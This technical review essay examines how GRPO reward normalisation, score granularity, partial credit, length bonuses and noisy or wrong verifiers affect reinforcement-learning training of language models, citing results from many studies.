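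Ye and colleagues show that normalised training moves the forecast towards an altered target. Leaving out GRPO's small constant, the target for outcome $k$ is

$$\tilde{q}(k) = \frac{q(k)/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q(j)/\sigma_j}$$

where $q(k)$ is the probability that the evidence supports and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rollouts' scores if outcome $k$ occurs. In the example, the two outcomes get weights of $0.8/1$ and $0.2/4$, so the target for the event is 94 percent instead of 80. Once the reports reach 94 percent, the same calculation gives a target of 98 percent. The policy becomes more and more certain although the evidence hasn't changed.

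Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with a logarithmic score, which also rewards honest probabilities. In both cases, the division made forecasts progressively worse on both scores, but the share of questions on which the outcome rated most likely was correct didn't change significantly. This is consistent with the example, where moving a forecast from 80 to 94 percent doesn't change which outcome is rated most likely. According to the formula, the division can also make forecasts too cautious when a question has more than two outcomes, but in these runs it made them too confident.

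### The case for normalisation

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that the division acts as an adaptive step size. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the variance of its 0-or-1 score is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is 50 percent and small when the policy almost always or almost never solves the problem. They prove, in a simplified model, that this variance limits the curvature of the training objective for that problem, which is how quickly the best update direction changes as the weights change.

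Training can safely take larger steps where the objective is nearly flat than where it is strongly curved, because a large step on a strongly curved objective can overshoot. Dividing by the standard deviation of a problem's scores adjusts the step size this way automatically. If the policy solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the division multiplies the expected update by about ten. If the policy solves it 50 percent of the time, the division only doubles the update. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has more influence.

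If the standard deviation of the scores, averaged over problems and updates, is below 0.4, the proof gives normalised training a better guarantee than training that only subtracts the mean. The standard deviation for a single problem is below 0.4 when the policy solves it less than 20 percent or more than 80 percent of the time.

Ge and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with grade-school word problems. After 300 updates, training accuracy with normalisation was about 3 percentage points higher on easy problems and 7 points on hard ones, though the gap later narrowed. They found no clear difference with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems. The theory explains this too, because adapting the step size helps only when the remaining problems differ in difficulty.

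The argument assumes exact scores. If a checker never errs and one rollout in eight passes, that rollout did reach the right answer, and it makes sense to learn a lot from it. If a judge's scores for eight responses differ by a few hundredths, the spread might reflect a flat objective or only noise, and the theorem doesn't cover noise. Ge and colleagues are therefore right about many problems that have reliable answer keys, while the criticism applies most strongly to fine-grained scores from noisy judges. Consistent with this, the 2025 study by Li and colleagues found that removing the division had little effect on mathematics problems with 0-or-1 scores.

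### When the scores barely differ

Without the division, groups with little variance cause a different problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give a bound on the part of the update that comes from the task. For prompt $x$, its size satisfies

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

where $R$ is the score and $C$ depends on how strongly the weights affect the probabilities of the responses. Other parts of the update don't depend on the score at all, such as the penalty for drifting from the reference model and a bonus that some developers add for varied responses. As the variance of the scores shrinks, these parts make up a larger share of the update.

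Wang and colleagues link this to a failure they call template collapse, in which the policy's reasoning still varies between attempts but depends less and less on the question. To test the role of variance, they trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. At each step, they ranked the prompts by how much their scores varied and trained each copy on a different quarter. The copies trained on the two quarters with the most variance solved 21.1 and 19.5 percent of the puzzles, while the other two solved 10.7 and 11.0 percent.

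The bound applies to advantages that GRPO has centred but not divided by the group's standard deviation. Dividing cancels the square root and leaves only $C$, so a low-variance group can produce a full-sized update. This is useful if the small score differences are real and harmful if they are noise. Not dividing limits the update even when the differences are real. Both choices have drawbacks because neither adds information about which response is better.

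### What the proposed fixes achieved

The simplest fix is to subtract the mean and leave out the division. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, does this because dividing gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always passes or almost always fails. A second option is batch-wide scaling, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In the example with two prompts, that standard deviation would be about 0.15. The typical advantage would then be 0.33 in the group of equal answers and 1.4 in the informative group, so the informative group would still count about four times as much.

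The measured effects vary widely:

| Change to standard GRPO | Study | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division removed | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Win rate on general instructions | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Division removed | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Win rate in creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Division removed, no prediction reward | Wang | Household tasks completed | 42.9% | 57.9% |
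| Dr. GRPO | Wang and colleagues | FrozenLake, a navigation game | 70.9% | 23.2% |
| Batch-wide scaling | Li and colleagues, 2026 | Recommended titles found, 27-billion-parameter model | 25.2% | 24.0% |
| Batch-wide scaling | Li and colleagues, 2026 | Recommended titles found, 3-billion-parameter model | 21.9% | 22.3% |

The two improvements in win rate are the most direct support for the derivation with $f_i$ and $e_i$, because they come from training with a learned reward model, whose scores are fine-grained and noisy. Removing the division also made the responses slightly more varied. But when the 2025 study combined this change with a reward for diversity, the win rate in creative writing fell by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

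The FrozenLake result is a reason not to remove the division everywhere. The game gives a 0-or-1 reward, and the player sometimes slips in an unintended direction. On the other three tasks in that study, Dr. GRPO and GRPO were within a point of each other. The large gap on FrozenLake may have occurred because 0-or-1 scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so removing the division makes the task part of the update at most half as large, while the drift penalty stays the same. But Dr. GRPO also changes how the algorithm averages over tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

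The evidence on batch-wide scaling is mixed. In the recommender study, batch-wide scaling did worse than GRPO's usual scaling in six of ten comparisons and slightly better in the other four. All ten used 0-or-1 scores, for which the usual scaling is relatively safe. Ge and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems and found that batch-wide scaling performed between normalisation and no division. Neither study tests batch-wide scaling with fine scores from a noisy judge, where it should help most.

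Another approach is to leave out prompts whose scores hardly vary. Wang and colleagues ranked the prompts in each batch by score variance and kept the highest-ranked ones until they accounted for a set share of the total variance, such as 90 percent. This raised the average peak success rate over four tasks by 6.9 points with PPO and 3.7 points with GRPO. Filtering helps only if the variance reflects real differences between attempts. When the researchers made FrozenLake's moves more random, the benefit disappeared once randomness reached 80 percent, because luck then produced much of the variance.

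A designer can also reduce the noise by grading each response several times. Averaging five independent judgements reduces an error of 0.05 to about 0.022. This helps when the responses in a group differ in quality. It doesn't help with eight equally good answers if GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, because the division scales the remaining noise back up to a typical advantage of 1.

Yin and colleagues use repeated judgements in a different way, to find unreliable rubric items. For each item, a judge gives five yes-or-no verdicts on each of 16 responses. The method then estimates two variances: $\sigma_B^2$, which measures how much the chance of a "yes" differs between responses, and $\sigma_W^2$, which measures how much the verdicts on a single response vary. It looks for items that satisfy

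$$\sigma_B^2 \ge \frac{\sigma_W^2}{5}$$

The right-hand side is the noise that remains after averaging five verdicts. The method usually drops an item for all 16 responses if the estimated probability that the item satisfies this condition is below 55 percent. The exceptions are items with very large weights and items for which it has too little evidence, which it keeps. With only one verdict per response, the method can't separate the two variances, so an item on which the judge decides at random can look as informative as a reliable one.

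Dropping these items raised the average score on medical and professional tasks by 3.09 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.66 points for a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with using every item and averaging the same five verdicts. Dropping the same share of items at random made the smaller model worse on all five test sets. With a threshold of 40 percent, the method dropped few items and gained at most 0.6 points. At 70 percent, it dropped so many useful items that it did worse than dropping none.

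The same judge model graded the responses in training and in the final tests, which could favour the method. But experts who didn't know which model had written which response also preferred the new method's responses, by 72 to 9 on medical questions and 79 to 18 on legal and financial ones, with the remaining pairs tied. The filter still keeps items on which the judge makes the same mistake every time, because the scores look stable. Yin and colleagues also still divide by the group's standard deviation, so when the responses are equally good, any noise in the remaining items can produce an update as large as a real difference in quality would.

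## Do finer scores train better models than coarse ones?

Finer scores sometimes train better models, but the published comparisons disagree and the gains are often small. A fine score lets the algorithm use differences between responses that a pass/fail score would hide. The extra levels help if those differences reflect quality, but they add little and can do harm if the differences come from the judge's noise or from something that doesn't matter for the task.

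### What pass/fail scores hide

A group is silent if its rollouts all get the same score, because the policy then learns nothing from it. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, calculate how often this happens with pass/fail scores. If each of $G$ rollouts passes independently with probability $q$, the group is silent with probability

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

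The first term covers groups in which every rollout passes, and the second covers groups in which every rollout fails.

| Chance that a rollout passes | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task that the policy passes 95 percent of the time produces as many groups with identical scores as one it passes 5 percent of the time. A developer can reduce the problem by sampling more rollouts, but 64 rollouts take about eight times as much computing as eight. A finer score can separate the same eight rollouts if some failures are better than others.

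A pass/fail score can discard much of the detail in a rubric score. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart disease, with a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. They then recalculated the scores of 6,000 responses from training under other rules. Under a pass/fail rule that required a response to meet every desirable criterion and no undesirable one, only 21 passed. Some that failed had earned between 88 and 92 percent of the available points.

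The responses came in 1,000 groups of six, so at least 979 groups would have given no training signal. When every criterion earned credit, 62 percent of the responses scored above zero. Ahmadi and colleagues didn't train a model on the pass/fail scores, and such a model would have written different responses. But with passes this rare, it would have had very little to learn from.

Pass/fail scores also lose information in groups with both passes and failures, because they can't rank two responses that both pass or both fail. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs. Even if four pass and four fail, which is the most informative split, 12 of the 28 are tied.

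### The argument for a third grade

Cole (2026) argues in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* that judges should use at least three grades, such as "not met", "partly met" and "fully met". His argument is about what we can learn from a set of verdicts about how a policy is changing.

Suppose that a judge forms a hidden score for each response on some criterion and reports a pass if the score is above a cutoff $\tau$. If the hidden scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the pass rate is

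$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu - \tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio matters. If the mean is 0.1 above the cutoff and the standard deviation is 0.1, the pass rate is 84 percent. If the mean is 0.2 above and the standard deviation is 0.2, the pass rate is also 84 percent.

In the second case, the good responses are better and the bad ones worse than in the first, but none crosses the cutoff, so every verdict stays the same. Applying several criteria and studying all the verdicts together would not reveal the difference. Training on these verdicts could make the worst responses worse without lowering the reward.

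A second cutoff, 0.1 below the first, can be added for "partly met". In the first case 97.7 percent of responses score at least "partly met", compared with 93.3 percent in the second, so the stretch becomes visible. Two cutoffs give two equations, which are enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation. Cole proves that under this normal model a third grade removes the ambiguity completely, so a fourth or fifth does nothing more to resolve it.

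He tested this with a judge that applied seven criteria to answers to mathematics and science questions from the MATH and SciBench datasets. He estimated the distributions of the hidden scores, then stretched one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. All 14 stretches changed the three-grade results, but none changed the pass/fail results. With 1,024 responses, a statistical test given the distributions before and after would detect each change at least 96.5 percent of the time.

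Using more grades also has drawbacks. The analysis assumes that the judge's cutoffs stay fixed, but they drifted measurably during training. Each cutoff also needs enough responses on both sides, and the judge gave the middle grade in only about 17 percent of its ratings overall and 7 percent for one criterion.

However many grades a judge gives, they can't distinguish real improvement from a change that raises the score on every criterion in the same way. A more confident style could have this effect if the judge mistakes it for competence. Cole constructed two hypothetical policies that would get identical scores, even on a continuous scale, although his model predicts an 18-point difference in their accuracy.

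There is limited evidence that this matters in practice. Cole made the stretches himself, and four searches through responses from real training runs found no change that was both harmful and perfectly hidden. His model of ordinary improvement also didn't fit medical questions. The argument is a good reason to record more than pass/fail when a judge can provide it, but Cole didn't compare how well policies learn from two grades and from three.

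### Marking proofs out of seven

Mathematical proofs suit finer scores because people already mark them that way. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) adopted the 0–7 scale of the major competitions. Its marking scheme for one problem about the roots of a polynomial gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials lack the same term, 2 for deducing that another polynomial lacks two consecutive terms, and 2 for proving that this is impossible if all its roots are real and distinct. A proof that stops after the second step can get at most 3 of the 7 points.

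Five experts with competition experience marked 435 proofs by three leading models of 2025. Even the strongest model scored 6 or 7 on fewer than 30 percent of the problems, so a pass mark of 6 would have failed most of the proofs without distinguishing between them.

Ma and colleagues then built an automatic grader, ProofGrader, and used it to choose the best of 16 proofs for each problem. The chosen proofs averaged 4.14 out of 7 by the experts' marks, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a binary (correct-or-incorrect) grader and 4.62 for those chosen using the experts' own marks. A binary grader is at a disadvantage in this test because it can't rank proofs that it puts in the same category.

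The scale probably doesn't account for the whole difference. ProofGrader also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and it combined several runs. With only the problem and general instructions, OpenAI's o3 gave marks that differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. Adding the reference solution and marking scheme reduced that to 0.96. Without them, GPT-4o's marks were off by 3.0 points, which makes most of the eight levels meaningless. Choosing among finished proofs is also an easier use of a grader than training, because the policy can't learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

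### Trials that change the scale

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare fine and coarse scores most directly, in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with eight responses per question. A judge scored each rubric criterion either as true or false or from 0 to 10. They ran the experiment with a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-20B. A third, still stronger model graded the trained policies on four test sets.

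The 0–10 ratings did better than true/false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons. They won seven of eight with the stronger judge but three of eight with the weaker one. The table gives the ratings' advantage in percentage points of the test score.

| Judge | Policy | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.1 | −1.1 | +2.9 | +3.1 |
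| Weaker | Qwen3-1.7B | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Stronger | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Stronger | Qwen3-1.7B | +0.8 | +0.5 | +3.2 | −0.2 |

The average advantage is 1.1 points with the stronger judge and 0.4 with the weaker one. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. In a smaller test, a 7-billion-parameter model that acted as both policy and judge did better with ratings on three of the four test sets.

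A rubric with many true/false items already has many possible totals, so this comparison doesn't test fine scores against pass/fail. Under true/false verdicts, 26 to 38 percent of response pairs were tied, which is lower than any pass/fail score could achieve with eight rollouts. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings tested, but they could not reduce the number of silent groups by much, because only 3 to 8 percent of groups were silent under true/false verdicts.

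The same study also suggests that silent groups can be less harmful than they seem. When the stronger judge gave true/false verdicts without first writing an explanation, the share of silent groups rose from 6 to 39 percent for Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions. The trained model's test scores barely changed, at 26.2 against 26.1 percent on HealthBench and 32.3 against 32.1 percent on RaR-Medicine, apparently because the remaining groups provided enough training signal.

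Ratings also didn't consistently make the judges more accurate. Measured against the combined verdicts of three stronger models, the weaker judge became more accurate with ratings in three of four settings, but the stronger judge became less accurate in all four. These figures aren't quite comparable, since a rating that is one point off counts as 90 percent right, while a wrong true/false verdict counts as entirely wrong. This partial credit may also explain why ratings looked more consistent when the judge graded a response repeatedly.

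*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite preference. Its policy was a verifier that read a question and two proposed solutions, one correct and one incorrect, and rated its confidence in each. The reward depended on how much higher the verifier rated the correct solution. The researchers compared a four-value scale (−2, −1, 1 and 2) with a scale from 0 to 10.

On the kind of task used in training, the coarser scale led to an average score of 56 percent over 16 attempts per problem, against 37 percent for the finer scale. On another kind of task, the averages were 53 and 50 percent. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed. It fell from 85 to 83 percent on the training task and stayed at 82 percent on the other. The coarser scale therefore seems to have made the policy more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Garg and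 colleagues attribute this to a stronger learning signal, because small amounts of partial credit had made the differences between rollouts very small.

However, this trial changed both the score the policy received and the answer format it had to learn. Rating confidence on an eleven-value scale may be a harder task. The result is a good reason to simplify a model's own confidence ratings, but weak evidence about how many levels an external judge should use.

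In Ahmadi and colleagues' training runs, some fine scores trained much better models than others. The original model was 36.2 percent accurate. Training it on a weighted share of the criteria met, following the rubric formula of Gunjal and colleagues, raised accuracy to 39.6 percent, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement. Two rewards that Ahmadi and colleagues designed raised it to 49.8 and 50.2 percent. Another reward gave every response some credit, but the model trained on it wasn't significantly better than the original.

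They attribute part of the success of their best reward to a bonus for prompts with long rubrics. But this bonus multiplies the scores of all six responses to a prompt by the same number, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it. The difference must come from something else, such as the criterion weights, the penalties for undesirable content or chance. The two better models also took about 60 percent longer to answer than the one trained on the weighted share, which suggests that their responses were longer. Longer responses may have met more criteria just by including more content.

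### Fine scores and response length

Another incentive can easily overturn small differences between scores. Developers often adjust rewards to discourage long responses, since models tend to write more as training proceeds. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied an adjustment of this kind to the same stored groups of responses, once with fine scores and once with the scores reduced to two levels. The adjustment changed the sign of 11.73 percent of advantages with fine scores, but only 0.30 percent with two levels. When an advantage changes sign, the algorithm discourages a response it would otherwise have reinforced, or the reverse.

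The arithmetic is simple. Let $r_i$ be a response's quality score, $\bar{r}$ the group's mean and $\bar{\delta}$ the average bonus that the group receives for brevity. A response that is better than average but earns no bonus gets a negative advantage if

$$0 < r_i - \bar{r} < \bar{\delta}$$

For example, suppose a long response scores 0.51 in a group with a mean of 0.50. If half the group gets a bonus of 0.04 for brevity, the mean rises to 0.52 and the long response is now below average. With pass/fail scores and eight rollouts, every response in a group with both passes and failures is at least 0.125 from the mean. The average bonus would have to exceed 0.125 to push a passing response that gets no bonus below the mean.

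Reversing a difference of 0.01 to prefer the shorter response is sensible if the difference is only noise, but the training results suggest that some of the lost differences mattered. Two existing methods that include length in the reward made responses about a third shorter than ordinary training did, and kept 68 to 76 percent of its improvement in quality. Weng and colleagues' method kept 98 to 102 percent at similar lengths. It calculates advantages from quality alone, then adds a bonus for the shorter responses among those with positive advantages, so the bonus can't change an advantage's sign.

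Developers can therefore keep fine scores and avoid this problem by changing the order of the calculation. But preserving the signs wasn't enough by itself. A version with a fixed bonus also preserved every sign, but it kept much less of the improvement than the full method, which reduces the bonus when the good responses differ clearly in quality.

### When another level helps

An extra level is useful if the grader can tell it apart from its neighbours. Suppose two responses differ in true quality by $\Delta$, and the judge scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $\tau$ (here the size of the error, not Cole's cutoff). The judge ranks them correctly with probability

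$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right)$$

Yin and colleagues regraded the same responses and estimated $\tau$ at about 0.054 for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and 0.015 for GPT-6 Astra on a scale from 0 to 1. For two responses that differ by 0.10, the formula gives 90 percent for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and nearly 100 percent for GPT-6 Astra. For a difference of 0.02, it gives only 60 percent for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash but 83 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Scoring in steps of 0.02 would therefore be reasonable for GPT-6 Astra, but such steps would be mostly noise for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

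A ranking that is right 60 percent of the time still contains more information than a tie. Random errors in the extra levels of a finer scale hurt mainly when training gives them too much weight, as GRPO does when it rescales the scores of nearly equal responses. Consistent errors are worse. If the judge scores longer responses slightly higher than shorter ones of equal quality, a fine scale rewards length in every group, while a coarse scale rewards it only for responses near a cutoff.

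This account fits Zhang and colleagues' result that ratings helped more reliably with the stronger judge. It also fits the finding that a marking scheme made the judges' scores for proofs much more accurate. Even the human experts agreed to within one point on only 87.5 percent of the proofs that more than one of them marked, so a difference between 4 and 5 is weak evidence that one proof is better than the other.

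In the trial by Garg and colleagues, the grader had labels showing which solution was correct, so judge noise can't explain why the finer scale did worse. The problem was then that the extra levels scored how strongly the policy stated its confidence, which a policy can change without getting better at telling the solutions apart.

None of these studies varied the number of levels and the judge's precision separately while keeping everything else the same. Such a trial could show where additional levels stop helping. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but they used only two judges and two scales.

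### Partial credit with a gate

Programming is a good setting for partial credit because unit tests are precise. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of them, the model had to change an existing software project. One set of hidden tests checked the requested change, and another checked that existing features still worked. The reward was

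$$R = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{new checks passed}}{\text{all new checks}} & \text{if every existing test still passes} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A rollout that passes 3 of 12 new checks and breaks no existing tests scores 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and breaks one of 100 existing tests scores 0.

The condition on existing tests keeps the policy from trading old features for new ones. If the score were the share of all 112 tests passed, a rollout that completes all 12 new checks but breaks three existing tests would pass 109 tests. A rollout that completes nine new checks and breaks nothing would also pass 109. The two would get the same score, although most users would much prefer the second. With the condition, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.75.

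The untrained model's failures show why partial credit could matter here. On the DeepSWE benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the requested feature, and 84 percent of failed attempts broke no existing tests. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and its attempt passed 121 of 137 tests. A pass/fail score would give this attempt 0, the same as an empty file.

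After training, the model did better on all six external benchmarks. Its success rate rose from 31.0 to 43.4 percent on DeepSWE and from 60.1 to 64.8 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark. These results show that gated partial credit can work well, but Mehta and colleagues didn't report a run with pass/fail scores, so we can't tell how much of the gain it caused. A gate can also bring back silent groups, because if every rollout breaks something, they all score 0 however much of the new feature they complete.

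Partial credit can also teach the policy to collect easy points. Suppose ten of 12 checks are easy and two are hard. A rollout that passes only the easy ones scores 0.83. Another passes both hard checks but only seven easy ones, so it scores 0.75. Training favours the first rollout, even though the policy may rarely pass the hard checks. A requirement's influence on the score also depends on how many tests someone happened to write for it. In the task with 20 requirements, one mistake caused 12 percent of the tests to fail.

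A designer can counter this by adding a bonus for complete success. One of Ahmadi and colleagues' rewards gives up to 15 points for partial success and 5 more for a perfect response. A response with 92 percent of the desirable points and no undesirable content gets 13.8, while a perfect one gets 20. But the bonus can influence training only if some responses earn it, and only 21 of the 6,000 did.

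Partial credit also means that a failed rollout can get a positive advantage, because GRPO compares it with the rest of its group. In one early training batch, Garg and colleagues found that 18 percent of rollouts were failures with positive advantages. In their scoring, a mildly wrong pair of ratings gets −1 and a badly wrong one gets −2. If seven of eight rollouts get −1 and one gets −2, the mean is −1.125. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each of the seven mildly wrong answers an advantage of +0.38, so training reinforces them.

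Whether this is a problem depends on why one failed attempt scores higher than another. A program that passes 121 of 137 tests is close to a correct program, so the designer usually wants to reinforce it. But a verifier that picks the wrong solution with less confidence may be no closer to picking the right one.

Garg and colleagues' remedy, CoRPO, compares each rollout's score with the group's mean or with a minimum score for success, whichever is higher, so a failed rollout never gets a positive advantage. The measured benefit was small. In training on programming problems, replacing GRPO with CoRPO raised average accuracy on mathematics from 60.2 to 61.7 percent but lowered accuracy on programming from 67.1 to 65.5 percent. In training on mathematics, the same change lowered accuracy on mathematics from 63.0 to 61.5 percent and left accuracy on programming almost the same, at 47.2 against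 47.0 percent. The test sets had fewer than 200 items each, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

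## How much random grading error can training tolerate?

In theory, training on scores with random errors still moves the policy in the right direction if the grader accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones. In experiments, these errors reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points.

### Why the signal survives

Suppose a checker accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones. A right answer then has an expected score of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. The difference, called J, is 0.7.

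Let $c$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let FPR be the false positive rate. If the checker's errors depend only on whether the response is correct, the expected score is

$$E[r \mid c] = \text{FPR} + Jc$$

If a share $\bar{c}$ of the group is correct, the group's expected mean is $\text{FPR} + J\bar{c}$. Subtracting the mean gives

$$E[r - \bar{r}] = J(c - \bar{c})$$

The false positive rate cancels because it raises every response's expected score equally. A perfect checker would give $c - \bar{c}$, so random errors multiply the average signal by J and leave its direction unchanged. For example, if two of eight rollouts are right, a perfect checker gives them +0.75 and the others −0.25. The noisy checker gives 70 percent of those values on average, or +0.525 and −0.175.

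The rewards in a single group can still be misleading. If only one of eight rollouts is right, the checker accepts on average 0.8 right answers and 0.7 wrong ones, so almost half of the answers it rewards are wrong. Training can still work over many groups because each right answer is eight times as likely to pass as each wrong one.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a second factor. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that in large groups the signal is multiplied by $J\sigma/\tilde{\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread that perfect scores would have and $\tilde{\sigma}$ is the spread of the noisy ones. With a quarter of the rollouts right, the product is 0.68, close to $J$. On a problem the policy solves 1 percent of the time, it is only 0.23, because most of the spread in the noisy scores then comes from false positives. Random errors therefore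 slow learning most on problems the policy almost never or almost always solves.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this result into a prediction about a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the share $w$ of wrong responses changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde{\sigma}}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, accuracy rises towards 100 percent, though more slowly than with a perfect checker: at J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, accuracy drifts. If J is below zero, accuracy falls towards zero. The title refers to the claim that, above zero, noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

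One experiment tested the effect of grading errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at random, with five runs for each setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
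| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The order of the results fits the theory, and the drop below zero is large. The claim about the eventual outcome is still untested, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps and the noisy runs might or might not have caught up with more training.

At J = 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives do. Rad and colleagues connect this with how fast accuracy converges at the end of training, but their formulas give faster convergence when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what they observed. The result does follow from their equation if we apply it to the start of training. At 12.8 percent accuracy, the checker with only false negatives accepts about 4 percent of responses, and the one with only false positives accepts about 74 percent. The first has a smaller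 $\tilde{\sigma}$ and so produces larger updates. If all problems are equally hard, its average push towards right answers is about 25 percent stronger in groups of eight, the size used here. Above 50 percent accuracy, the equation gives larger updates for the checker with only false positives. The finding may therefore hold only for problems that the policy usually fails.

### Reversing the scores of whole groups

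Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known case of tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the scores of all responses, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right ones 0. With 40 percent of problems reversed, the model's best accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent for clean scores and about 5 percent before training. Training collapsed when they reversed 50 percent of the problems.

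One proposed explanation for why the model learned so well is that responses with wrong answers still contain useful reasoning. A simpler explanation is that reversing a share $p$ of the scores gives J = $1 - 2p$, which is still 0.2 at 40 percent and reaches zero at 50 percent.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test with GRPO. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and measured the average share of unit tests passed on 90 others. Reversing all of a group's scores turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so if this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$. Late in training, scores dropped by less than 1 point at noise rates up to 20 percent, and by 2.0 points at 30 percent. At 40 percent, the best score was 8.3 points lower. The study is small, and at 20 percent noise its confidence interval includes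 a drop of up to 2.9 points.

Errors in single responses did more damage than errors across whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the grades of 10 percent of individual responses, or 10 percent of individual test results, the best score fell by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models. Reversing the grades of 10 percent of whole groups lowered it by about half a point. J is 0.8 in each case, so it can't explain the difference.

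Silent groups probably explain part of it. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt fail every test, so the group should be silent and produce no update. If the checker reverses all 16 grades, every response passes and the group is still silent. If it reverses each grade independently with 10 percent probability, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one response passes by mistake. If only one does, it gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15} \approx +3.87$, and the error causes a large update.

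Lv and colleagues argued that flipping the grades of individual responses only slows convergence and hardly affects the final result. The newer figures suggest otherwise, although most rest on one or two runs. Real checkers' errors are probably neither fully independent nor fully shared across responses to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight rollouts for the same prompt, where 0 would mean independent errors. Some of that correlation may reflect the difficulty of the prompt.

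### When the answer key is wrong

In these experiments, the errors change each time a prompt comes up, so they partly average out. Errors from a wrong answer key recur every time, because the checker rejects every right answer to that question and accepts any wrong answer that matches the key. If a share $m$ of wrong answers match the key, J for that question is $-m$, even if J over the whole dataset is well above zero.

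Zhu and Kang (2026) studied this kind of error in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They began with a dataset from an earlier study, which had treated all the labels as wrong and still reported large gains. They checked the labels with GPT-5 Pro, a second model acting as judge, and manual review, and found that 16.4 percent were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the earlier checker had missed an equivalent expression. They removed the correctly labeled problems, which left 12,769 with wrong labels.

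They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Training on the wrong labels instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another school competition. As they raised the share of wrong labels from 10 to 100 percent, the drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

The wrong labels were mistakes the same model had made earlier, so it easily learned to repeat them. Its average reward was 149 percent higher than in training on correct labels.

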